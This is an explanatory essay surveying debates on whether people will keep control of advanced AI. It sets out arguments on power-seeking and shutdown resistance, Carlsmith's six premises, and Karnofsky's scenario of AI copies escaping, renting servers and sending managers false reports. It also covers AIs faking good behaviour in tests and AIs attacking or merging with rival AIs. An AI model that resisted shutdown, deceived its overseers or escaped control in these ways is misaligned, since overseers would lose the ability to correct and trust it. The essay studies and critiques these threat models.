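They expect that as machines take over more work, a growing share of human jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it. The blogger theahura objects in *AI is not a normal technology* (2026) that nobody has explained why AI couldn't also manage other AIs. If it could do so better and more cheaply than people, companies would have a strong reason to let it.

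Narayanan's reply is that laws and politics should keep AI from owning companies and hiring and firing people. He said in July that such a future would already be a catastrophe for human dignity and democratic government, even if the AI was perfectly aligned. He doesn't claim that prevention is guaranteed. The view is partly a prediction and partly a recommendation. Evidence that companies are handing over control would count against the prediction but make the recommendation more urgent.

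This approach relies heavily on governments. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at the ordinary policymaking it requires, because too many people can block a decision. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called institutions an important source of stability but said they needed serious reform. They announced a research organisation, STABL, to study what slows AI's effects on society and how to make society more resilient. They still expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI does, which slows the reforms as well as the spread of AI.

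### Capable AI as a set of services

Institutions would find capable AI easier to control if it were not an independent agent. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that it does not have to be one. He called his alternative "comprehensive AI services".

A service in this sense receives a task, uses limited time and resources, delivers a result and stops. It may be far better than any person at the task, but it needs no goals beyond it. A translation system, for example, can contain a great deal of knowledge about the world without having any goal of changing it.

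Drexler then applied the idea to AI research, which also consists of tasks, such as designing models, preparing data and testing results. As services take over these tasks, AI development speeds up without any single system having to rewrite itself. Eventually, some services develop new ones on request, so that together they can do anything people want done. General intelligence is then a property of the whole collection and its ability to grow, so no single system needs every ability.

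Suppose a city needs flood defences. One AI service draws up fifty plans, a second estimates their costs, and a third looks for faults. The council chooses a plan, and other machines build it under a permit. All the services might be superhuman, but none needs to have the goal of getting the defences built, so none has a reason to resist if the council cancels the project. Takeover scenarios usually involve a system that pursues a goal over a long period and treats human interference as an obstacle. If Drexler is right, people can have superhuman capability without creating such a system.

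He argued only that people could get the same benefits without agents that have long-range goals, not that such agents were impossible. But customers may prefer agents. Managing fifty plans and three reports takes time, and a company might pay much more for a system it could tell to run its warehouses. If a rival's system could reorganise deliveries overnight, a company that waited for a committee to meet would lose business. Narayanan and Kapoor call giving AI whole jobs from start to finish "an ever-present temptation". They expect the resulting accidents to discourage companies from going too far.

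AI products in 2026 fit neither picture exactly. Developers have combined translation, coding, research and planning in single general models, which they sell as agents. Narayanan complains that companies want customers to treat these agents as black boxes. His group and its partners have tested whether agents can build an app and upload it to Apple's App Store. But much of the work is still bounded. A project in the Remote Labor Index, for example, ends when the agent hands over its files. When Claude Fable 5.2 coordinates a thousand subagents, each does a limited job, much like one of Drexler's services, but the lead model divides up the work.

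Drexler's point that great capability doesn't require long-range goals has held up better than the hope that people would keep the pieces separate. Agents still have limits, and some companies have regretted rushing to automate their processes, for instance when an agent deleted live data. In August 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor reported early evidence from two case studies that agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, according to *At a glance*, a list of their essays. But if people stay involved because of these limits, their role will shrink as agents improve.

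### Raising capability only as fast as safeguards

In a more cautious version of the view, people continue to advance AI only while they can control it. They need not assume that safeguards will keep up with capability, as long as they stop development when the safeguards fall behind.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human ability in *People must remain in control of the future*. AI companies would agree on the limits and show that sufficient safeguards are in place before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender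 humanity's control of its future. They also warned that people might be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it was vastly beyond their understanding.

This differs greatly from the approach of Narayanan and Kapoor, who would let capability rise and restrict what AI can reach. Altman and Brockman would restrict capability itself, which requires a way to measure it. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested using perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

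Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each new token (a word or part of a word), gives a probability to every possible continuation. If it gave the N tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, … p_N, its perplexity is:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gave two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, because the product is 1/16, its square root is 1/4, and perplexity is the inverse of that. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. To compare their models fairly, companies would have to test them on the same text and allow for differences in how they divide words into tokens.

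However, a model can become more capable without predicting text any better. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards, can make it much better at completing them. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its agents became more capable.

Any measure of a single model also has a problem of scope. Running a thousand copies of a model, or giving it access to professional software, can greatly increase what AI can bring about without changing the model's perplexity. A useful limit would probably have to combine several measures, including tests of what agents can do with the tools and computing power they will have.

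In a 2026 commentary with the same title as the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the education writer Stephen Downes more bluntly called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because a requirement to demonstrate safeguards could delay a dangerous system. But if the companies decide for themselves when to loosen a limit, they will be most likely to do so when they most want to exceed it.

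The agreement would also have to cover companies that are a little behind. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting access to dangerous capabilities would delay their spread by a few months at most, because the basic techniques are widely known and rivals soon catch up. If that is right, a limit would need the support of many companies and governments, and a way to detect violations.

### Control by a few people

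If people stay in control of very capable AI, only a few of them may hold that control. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) describe a set of views they call the "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first company or state to automate AI research will keep extending its lead. It can then develop weapons that destroy its rivals' defences while losing little itself, and afterwards stop anyone else from building comparable AI. The doctrine assumes that the winner can control its superintelligence, so most people would lose control to the winner rather than to AI.

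The argument depends on progress speeding up. If AI doubles in capability once a year, by some measure, a three-month lead makes the leader about 19% more capable than its nearest rival. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader eight times as capable. A lead that hardly mattered before could become decisive, although the rival might steal the model or attack before that happened.

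A government with such an advantage could watch everyone and replace soldiers and officials who might have refused its orders, which is the danger in AI-Dystopia. A company could also gain control. Narayanan and Kapoor mention one whose AI agent runs almost every consumer device, so one mistake could destroy data everywhere. They consider the concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident.

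They propose spreading AI widely, partly through open models that anyone can download and run. Many companies, agencies and citizens would then have capable AI, and defenders could use the same tools as attackers. They argue that strict controls meant to contain superintelligence would bring about the concentration they fear, because someone would have to decide who may build or use AI. Kapoor and Narayanan add that such powers tend to grow. In the 1990s, the US government restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

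Altman and Brockman also say that competition helps to prevent a concentration of power, but this conflicts with their proposal for a shared limit on capability. Such a limit works only if someone can enforce it, and enforcement becomes harder as AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this dilemma. They say that open models would help to govern AI if it is a normal technology, as they expect, but could unleash an uncontrollable superintelligence if they are wrong.

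Sharing models may not be enough to share power, either. A citizen with a laptop and a company with a million chips could download the same model, but the company could run far more copies of it. Spreading control would mean spreading computing power as well.

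## The view that uncontrolled AI will take over

Other writers expect that once AI can make and carry out its own plans, people will lose control of it and it will permanently take power from them. Aaronson and Barak's Paperclipalypse is one such future. In one version, a single system or a coordinated group of systems becomes far more capable than all of humanity. In the other, AI systems are only about as capable as people, but win because there are so many of them. Both versions need a reason for AI systems to seek power.

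### Why so many goals are a reason to seek power

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2013) imagined a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. It can't win if somebody unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that. If the roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill him, because nothing in its goal counts against murder. More computing power would improve its play and money would pay for tutors, so it also has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would resist learning checkers, because that would leave less time for chess.

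Staying switched on, keeping its goal and gaining resources are useful steps toward almost anything an AI might be trying to do, so it could take them without hating people or having a survival instinct. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called such steps "convergent" instrumental values and concluded that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

How strong the reason is depends on the situation. Suppose people are about to switch an agent off. Achieving its goal is worth V to the agent, and the chance of this is p if it keeps running and q if it doesn't. Resistance works with probability r and costs c, which includes any punishment and any harm the agent minds causing. An agent that maximises expected value resists when:

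r × (p − q) × V > c

Let V be 100, p 0.9, q 0.5 and c 5. If resistance has a 1% chance of working, the expected gain is 0.4, which is less than c, so the agent lets people switch it off. If the chance is 50%, the expected gain is 20, which is more than c, so it resists. The agent has the same goal in both cases but more power in the second, so good behaviour in a weak system is poor evidence of how a strong one will behave.

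The inequality also shows which assumptions the argument needs. The goal must depend on the agent's continued operation, so that p is greater than q. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that this is true by definition for any goal that takes time to achieve, but that it shows only that the agent has an incentive, not that it will act on it. The agent must also choose actions by their results and not care much about the harm it does. Omohundro thought designers could counter these drives by giving AI cooperative goals, backed by laws and enforcement.

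An agent with a modest goal can still have reason to seek more resources. Making 32 paperclips takes very little, but an agent that maximises the probability that it has made exactly 32 can always count them again, build a better counting machine or guard the pile, and more resources help with all of these. The goal is safe only if the agent also stops trying once it is sure enough. Drexler's services have such a limit, because each one uses a fixed budget and then stops.

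In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that most agents would pursue it to the point of catastrophe. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. In the inequality, his c is very large. A takeover requires an agent that cares so little about humanity that it would accept permanently disempowering everyone to achieve its goals.

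In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize the argument mathematically. As Thorstad explains their theorem, under most ways of assigning values to an agent's possible situations, the agent does better by keeping more options open, and shutdown leaves it only one. In a simplified case, an agent can end up in any of four states, one of which is shutdown. If each state is equally likely to be the one it values most, it will avoid shutdown three times out of four.

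Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. By the same theorem, most agents would go to Dreamland. If that seems wrong, because counting one sheep is much like counting another, then the number of available states is a poor guide to what an agent will do. Developers also don't pick an AI system's values at random. A decent person isn't likely to harm an old lady just because there are more ways to harm her than to help her across the street.

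In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the argument. He proves that we can't always tell which of two options an agent would find more empowering unless we know its goals. An agent that is content with most outcomes wants the power to rule out a few terrible ones, while an agent that likes only a few outcomes wants the power to bring those about. But nearly any agent would gain from being able to bring about whatever it wanted. Whether AI would attempt a takeover therefore depends partly on whether it could succeed. Power-seeking is easiest to predict when near-absolute power is within reach, and much harder to predict in a world like today's, where nobody can get it and trying is dangerous.

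### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (April 2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set out the case for a takeover as six premises and gave each a probability. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as science, hacking or military strategy), make plans to achieve objectives, and understand how power over people would help. He calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

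Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true. The last column multiplies them together.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
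| 4. Some systems in use seek power in this way and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the separate premises. He warned that long chains of premises can bias the final estimate downward, because people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability.

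By late 2026, his first two premises look much more likely to be true than they did in 2021, since companies already sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks. If both are treated as certain and his other figures stay the same, the combined probability is 9.9%. Most of the remaining doubt concerns whether developers can prevent power-seeking and whether people can stop it once it starts.

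Narayanan and Kapoor's shop robot illustrates an objection to Premise 3, that nobody keeps using a product that misbehaves. Carlsmith agrees that developers won't knowingly release a useless or openly defiant system, but he worries about systems that do well in tests. In his analogy, scientists breed chimpanzees that are cleverer than people and reward them with food for designing vaccines. The chimpanzees cooperate in the laboratory, though they would seize power if that got them more food. When a pandemic breaks out, people are under enormous pressure to use them, and each new job gives the chimpanzees more influence.

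Training may also hide a problem without fixing it. Penalising a system for lying could teach it to avoid only the lies that people detect. Still, Carlsmith gave this premise a probability of only 40%. He thought that training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that a system would have a reason to pretend only under quite specific conditions.

Premises 4 and 5 hold only if people fail to correct AI systems that misbehave, and here the pace of progress matters most. A trillion dollars of damage is roughly six times what Hurricane Katrina caused, which is far short of losing control of the world. If capability rises gradually, people will first catch weaker systems stealing or escaping. Companies would then recall products, and governments might ban some of them. People have held back from technologies before, including human cloning and, in some countries, nuclear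 power.

Carlsmith thinks such corrections may well be enough, but gives several reasons not to rely on them. People can notice a problem and still not solve it, as with the climate, which is still warming even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. As systems become more capable, they get better at predicting which attempts people would detect, so fewer incidents might mean that the systems are safer or only that they are more careful about what they attempt. Less cautious developers may also carry on and put pressure on the others to follow.

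The same disagreement divides Yampolskiy from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments the two men made in separate podcast interviews. LeCun expects countermeasures to appear along with each new threat, such as personal AI assistants that block manipulative messages much as spam filters block spam. Yampolskiy thinks that permanent safety would require enormously complex software to run for a century or more without a single serious bug, and that there would be no second chance. They agree about what AI can do now, and both consider extinction unacceptable. They disagree about how fast capability will grow and whether people could recover from a failure, and evidence can help answer both questions.

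### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, are far more confident than Carlsmith. They published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They think most of what AI will bring is hard to foresee, but that it is easy to foresee people losing control of superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

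The argument for this view starts from how companies make AI. As a critical review in Mind Matters (2025) summarises it, developers grow a model rather than craft it. Unlike an engineer who designs a bridge and knows what each part is for, a company that trains a model adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody can tell from the result what the model's goals are.

The goals that emerge will probably differ from the ones the developers intended. "You don't get what you train for," Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Evolution gave our ancestors a taste for sugar and fat, which led them to nourishing food when it was scarce. Once people could make Oreos and Doritos, the same taste led them away from nourishing food. Similarly, a model that is helpful today might pursue something quite different when it has more options.

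The next step in the argument is that a superintelligence would pursue its goals persistently. MIRI argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as goal-oriented behaviour, since a system that keeps finding ways around obstacles behaves as though it has a goal. Reason's hostile review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, objects that the book builds its conclusion into its definition of intelligence. The objection has some merit, since Drexler's services would solve long problems without long-range goals. But companies are trying to build agents that do pursue such goals, so a superintelligence may pursue its goals persistently in practice even if intelligence doesn't require it.

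MIRI's introductory statement, *The problem* (2025), argues that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people, and that most states of the world it might try to bring about would be incompatible with human life. People need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air and farmland. An AI that covered the planet with power stations and computers could kill everyone without being hostile to them. If it was far more capable than humanity, people couldn't stop it. The book's sixth chapter is called "We'd Lose", and its online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*, adds that trying to contain or keep up with superintelligent AI would be risky.

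The weakest step in the argument is probably the move from imperfect goals to catastrophic ones. Developers can inspect a model, test it in invented situations and retrain it if it goes wrong, although not perfectly, whereas evolution could do none of this with our ancestors' brains. Thorstad adds that the standard examples of misdirected training involve very simple systems, such as an agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests with them. A model trained on most of human writing understands what people mean. He told GPT-4o, an already dated OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. When he asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused for sensible moral reasons.

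Understanding a value is different from caring about it. Aguirre makes this point in *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his book, by comparing AI to psychopaths who know what other people consider wrong and can follow those norms when it suits them. Thorstad's conversation shows that the model knew the right answer. It is much weaker evidence of what a more capable system would do if it could run the trials and nobody could stop it. But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires that training would normally produce a system that acts badly in that position, not just that it could.

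If Carlsmith's first two premises were certain and the last stayed at 95%, the middle three would each have to be about 98% likely to give a 90% chance of catastrophe. He put them at 40%, 65% and 40%. The comparison with MIRI's figure is rough, because that figure is for extinction and assumes that governments don't step in. Even so, a figure that high requires near-certainty that alignment fails, that the failure does great damage and that nobody can contain it. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument by someone who agrees with about half of the book, says the book proves much less than it claims. That criticism seems fair, though a much weaker conclusion would still be alarming.

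### How human-level AI could win by numbers

A takeover might not require superintelligence. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems no smarter than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. He sets aside why they would attack and considers only what would happen if they did.

Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level system will already have enough hardware to run a huge number of copies. Karnofsky's estimate of how many draws on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and rests on these assumptions:

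- The first such system arrives around 2036 and can do more or less any intellectual work that a person could do remotely from a computer.
- Training it takes 10³⁰ calculations.
- Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second.
- Its owner then spends as much computing on running copies as it spent on training.

Dividing 10³⁰ by 10¹⁴ gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or roughly 317 million years. That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year. The copies would outnumber the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than 100 to 1 and would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population. If they worked at a human pace without breaks, they would work as many hours as 1.3 billion full-time employees.

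The calculation assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate. At her central estimate, the same training compute would run about 32 million copies. Karnofsky replies that using her central figures throughout would give more copies, because the training compute would rise too. The calculation also assumes an AI that can fully replace a remote worker, which the models of late 2026 cannot do, and every copy would share the original's gaps in ability.

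The copies could then earn money as programmers or traders, use it to rent more hardware, and look for ways to run more copies on the same chips. Karnofsky thinks they could soon number in the billions, with an economy of their own at least as large as the human one.

The AIs would still have to act together, and Karnofsky assumes they would without showing it. Copies of a model share their training, but this doesn't guarantee that they share a goal. If each of Omohundro's chess robots has the goal of winning its own games, two of them would compete for the same servers. Omohundro notes that even copies with exactly the same goal would usually still protect themselves, because each is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

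Karnofsky compares the copies to people before a revolution, who avoid doomed attacks on their own but join in once victory looks possible. Carlsmith adds that copies may share information much better than human groups do, and that AI systems with different goals might still cooperate against people. People could lose even if AI systems were not united, just as chimpanzees have no say in the world even though no single human rules it. Rivalry among AI systems would protect people only if some of those systems had a reason to side with people.

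### Whether software can win a physical fight

Karnofsky argues that AI copies in revolt would first need a base that people couldn't easily shut down, since people could otherwise try to stop them by switching off the data centres. The copies might pay, persuade or blackmail people into buying land and servers in their own names. Or they might take over a company's computers while sending its managers false reports that everything was running normally. From there they could make money, design weapons and break into the systems that control other people's robots and drones. He asks readers to imagine hundreds of millions of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet, a threat that few of us would dismiss just because those people had no bodies here.

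Physical work would still slow uncontrolled AIs down. Carlsmith points out that new technology can require laboratories, workers and long experiments, that a chip factory costs billions of dollars, and that large construction projects are hard to hide. A takeover would be much easier if people had already built many automated factories, vehicles and weapons. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations adopt AI slowly, a hostile system will have less to seize, and people will have more time to notice an attempt.

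Caution about adoption might not be enough, though. If people ran only a few human-level systems, one that escaped would have plenty of spare computing power to use. It could break into some servers, make a few copies of itself and recruit someone to rent more servers. From outside, this might look like an ordinary trading firm. Karnofsky, borrowing a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". The danger depends heavily on computer security, and defenders would have AI too.

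An AI could win such a fight without killing everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that extinction needs a separate explanation, because people live in many places and in very different conditions, and some could adapt even to a worldwide disaster. Anyone who predicts extinction has to show why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail. Carlsmith only has to show that people would permanently lose power, and Karnofsky counts confinement or slavery as defeat. Yudkowsky and Soares have a harder case to make because they predict that nobody would survive.

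## The view that many AI systems will keep one another in check

Some writers expect a multipolar outcome, in which several AI systems or groups of systems hold power and none can dictate to the rest. The opposite is a singleton, a single agent or bloc with no effective rival. These writers argue that people could be fairly safe in a multipolar world even if nobody fully controlled the AI, because each system would have to take the others into account. The takeover scenarios assume instead that one AI system outgrows all the others, or that many systems act together against people. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of its book *Gaming the Future*, treats AI systems as new participants in the voluntary cooperation that built human civilisation.

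### Safety in numbers

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein begin a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem by supposing that each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's goals. If one takes over, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome, but if many share power, about a tenth of them will have those goals. People could also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

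How much it helps to have many AI systems depends on how many of them must be aligned to keep people safe. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of being aligned, independently of the others. With 20 systems, the chance that at least one is aligned is about 88%. But if people need five aligned systems to be safe, the chance is only about 4%, which is worse than the 10% they would get from a single system. The systems' goals may also not be independent. If every company trains its AI in much the same way, one mistake could leave all 20 misaligned, and having 20 would then be no safer than having one.

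Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that people could die as bystanders in a long war among AI systems. If such wars were likely enough, gambling once on one system might be better. They still tentatively prefer many systems.

Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, reaches the same conclusion by comparing three cases. In the worst case, no AI cares about people. A single ruling AI could exterminate them at will, but if several AIs were competing, one might prevent an extermination that would strengthen a rival. In the best case, every AI means well. If one misunderstood what people want and, for example, kept everyone happy with drugs, others could step in. In the middle case, some AIs side with people and others don't, so people can choose allies and fight for their future.

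The middle case is the most persuasive because people have a powerful ally in it. In the worst case, an AI might protect people to weaken a rival, but it might just as well attack them if they were useful to the rival.

### Whether one AI pulls ahead

Rivalry among AI systems can protect people only while it lasts. Wu argues that even a great breakthrough takes time to turn into power. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb did not explode until July 1945, and even then the United States did not gain control of the world. Rivals can use such delays to catch up, and they need only enough strength to resist, which is usually easier to get than enough to dominate.

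Hoffman's *Paths to singleton* examines what would let one agent move permanently ahead of the others. Much depends on whether a lead makes it easier to get further ahead. Suppose two AI projects have 110 and 100 units of capability. If both grow by 50% a year, the leader stays 10% ahead. If the growth rate rises in proportion to capability, so that 100 units bring 50% growth and 200 units bring 100%, the lead widens to 34% after three years and 69% after four. If growth slows as capability rises, the lead narrows.

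Commerce tends to keep any one company's lead in AI small. When a company rents out its best AI, rivals can use it to improve their own. Secrets also leak, and it is easier to repeat a discovery than to make it first. But at some point a company might gain more from using all its AI to develop better AI than from renting it to customers, and it could then move ahead quickly.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi (2026) thinks a very fast breakaway is unlikely. His estimate depends on r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, AI that does its own research could improve faster and faster. If r is below 1, its progress would slow down. He considers the two about equally likely on past data. But those data come from a period when researchers kept getting more chips and training data, and neither could grow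 much during a sudden explosion. He therefore puts the chance of such an explosion at 5 to 10%. The estimates of r are very noisy, so this figure is mostly his personal judgment.

Hoffman points out that one project's belief that it can create a singleton also gives the others a reason to race, even if they think it is mistaken, because losing would leave them with nothing. The same fear can affect governments. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that advances in AI could upset the balance of power between states and make a great-power war more likely.

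### When the leader would attack

A leading AI still has to eliminate its rivals to become a singleton. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a race between the first AI's attack and the second AI's defence. Three lengths of time decide the result:

- Attack time (AT) is how long the first AI takes to plan and carry out an attack that permanently disables an undefended rival.
- Defence time (DT) is how long the second AI takes to put up a defence that works.
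- Lag time (LT) is how far the second AI's development is behind the first's.

The leader wins if its attack comes before the defence is ready:

AT < LT + DT

If the second AI is 60 days behind the leader, an attack takes 6 days and a defence takes 3, the leader wins easily. If the lag is 15 days, an attack takes 30 and a defence takes 3, the second AI is ready on day 18 and both survive. The time an AI needs to become capable of attacking or defending makes no difference, because the model assumes it is the same for both systems.

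Since nobody knows these times, the draft also uses probabilities. The leader is sure to win if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time. Someone who expects a lag of months and attacks and defences that take days might give this a 92% chance. In the example with the 15-day lag, if the three times vary by only a few days, the chance of a singleton is about 0.3%. If the standard deviation of the lag is 10 days instead of 3, the chance rises to about 13%.

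Attacks may well be quicker than defences, at least in computer security. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find one at random. The defender has a 99% chance of missing the flaw the attacker found. The defender becomes safe only after finding nearly all the flaws, which takes far more work than finding one.

An AI that could win might still decide not to attack. In a second version of the model, the leader compares the value of winning (W), of attacking and failing (F), and of leaving its rival alone (N). If p is its chance of winning, it attacks when:

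p > (N − F) / (W − F)

Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to the leader and not attacking is worth 60. If a failed attack would leave it only slightly worse off, with 50, the leader attacks when its chance of success is above 20%. If its rival would respond to a failed attack by retaliating or ending trade, leaving the leader with 0, it attacks only when that chance is above 60%.

Having more rivals also discourages an attack, because the leader has to beat them all. A leader with a 90% chance against each of five rivals has only a 59% chance of beating all five if the results are independent, which is slightly too low to justify an attack in this example. But if all five use the same security software, one flaw might let the leader beat them all, and its chance would go back up to about 90%. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has a further reason to defend itself first, since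 a stronger rival may already be preparing to attack.

These results suggest some ways to keep a multipolar world stable, such as harsher penalties for failed attacks and automatic repair of software flaws. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are less sure about encouraging more AI projects. That would shorten the lag between projects, but it would also make it harder to agree not to build dangerous systems and harder to catch the ones that escape.

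The models assume that AI systems don't bargain. The draft justifies this by arguing that a leader could accept concessions and attack anyway, which is a commitment problem. The models can help predict whether AI systems would survive conflict with one another. They don't apply well to a conflict between AI and people, which would be more like a conventional war, so they can't help predict whether people would survive one.

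### Merging instead of fighting

AI systems could also stop being rivals without a fight. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared them to two companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts. Merging avoids some of that but makes it harder to get everyone to work for the good of the whole. Two AI systems might avoid that difficulty too, by building a third AI to pursue a combination of their goals. If one had 70% of their resources and the other 30%, they might weight their goals 70 to 30.

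For people, the result would be much like a singleton, even though no AI had defeated another. The new system would give no weight to human goals unless people had been strong enough to take part in the deal, or one of the original systems already cared about them.

It isn't clear how easy merging would be. Assadi points out that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that either side could hide a flaw in the AI they built together. A blog post, *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), considers close mergers unlikely while AI is near human level, but says it is unclear how long that would last or what people could do with the time.

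In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai adds that an AI that lets people shut it down or change its goals can hardly merge with one that doesn't, because people could then change what the two had agreed to. If merging makes AI systems more powerful, controllable ones will be at a disadvantage.

### Laws that AI systems need for themselves

AI systems that don't merge will need some way to settle disputes, and the economist Robin Hanson thinks it could protect people as well. *Prefer Law To Values* (Hanson, 2009) compares living among vastly more capable machines to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree needs the locals to respect her property, but she doesn't need them to share her values or want her skills. If AI systems keep the peace among themselves with the same law they apply to people, Hanson expects people to live comfortably on what they own.

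One objection is that AI systems could take people's property. According to *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, theft seems to benefit an AI system when the property's value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeds the value of anything its human owner would produce with it.

Assadi replies that this leaves out the effect on everyone else's property. Alaska's wealth, not counting federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it, and would easily win a war if Alaskans resisted. He thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards, so people would stop working and investing. AI systems that own property would have the same reason not to take people's property, because any of them might be the next to lose theirs.

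How well this deters theft depends on how much people own. Suppose all property is worth 1,000, and AI systems are considering seizing people's share. If people own 10%, the AI systems already have 900, so they would lose by the theft if the damage to trust cut the value of all property by more than 10%. If people own 90%, the AI systems have only 100, so they would gain even if the theft destroyed 80% of all value, because they would be left with 200. The argument is therefore weakest early on, when people still own almost everything.

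Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of their book's online supplement, that AI systems could respect one another's property without respecting ours, just as a farmer can take eggs from his hens without getting a reputation as a thief. AI systems might also be able to inspect one another's minds, so they would have less need to judge whether another AI is trustworthy by how it treats people. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They predict that the humans there would take over, though it is hard to say how or when.

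Assadi expects people to be in a better position than hens or mice, because AI will enter the economy gradually, and people and AI systems will spend years working in the same organisations under the same laws. An ice cream seller on a beach is far less sophisticated than Amazon, yet Amazon doesn't seize his cart. In Assadi's view, the conquests that took almost everything from the conquered, such as the 19th-century colonisation of Tasmania, tended to happen when very unequal societies met suddenly and shared no legal system.

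One of Assadi's own examples supports the opposite view. The Cherokees had treaties with the US government and had taken up modern farming, but Andrew Jackson's administration still took their land and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi considers this a mistake because it made other tribes less willing to negotiate. But property law among the settlers continued much as before, as Yudkowsky and Soares would predict. The ice cream seller also has courts and police run by people, and he might be less safe if Amazon ran them.

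AI systems would have a stake in the law only if it gave them rights. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that today's law puts people and AI in a prisoner's dilemma: each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue those who harm them, much as companies can. But AI systems that own themselves and their earnings are harder for people to control, and Narayanan wants the law to keep AI from owning companies at all.

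### Precedents from animals and empires

Law may not be the only source of peace. In nature, species with different interests seldom fight until one is extinct. Some pairs help each other, which biologists call mutualism. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, probably because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves find it easier to catch rodents near the monkeys, and have learned to leave the young ones alone. Other species avoid each other, as swimmers avoid jellyfish, and most are indifferent to each other, as people are to plankton. Greater power makes it easier to exterminate a rival, but also to avoid one or cooperate with it, so an AI that could destroy people might never find doing so worthwhile.

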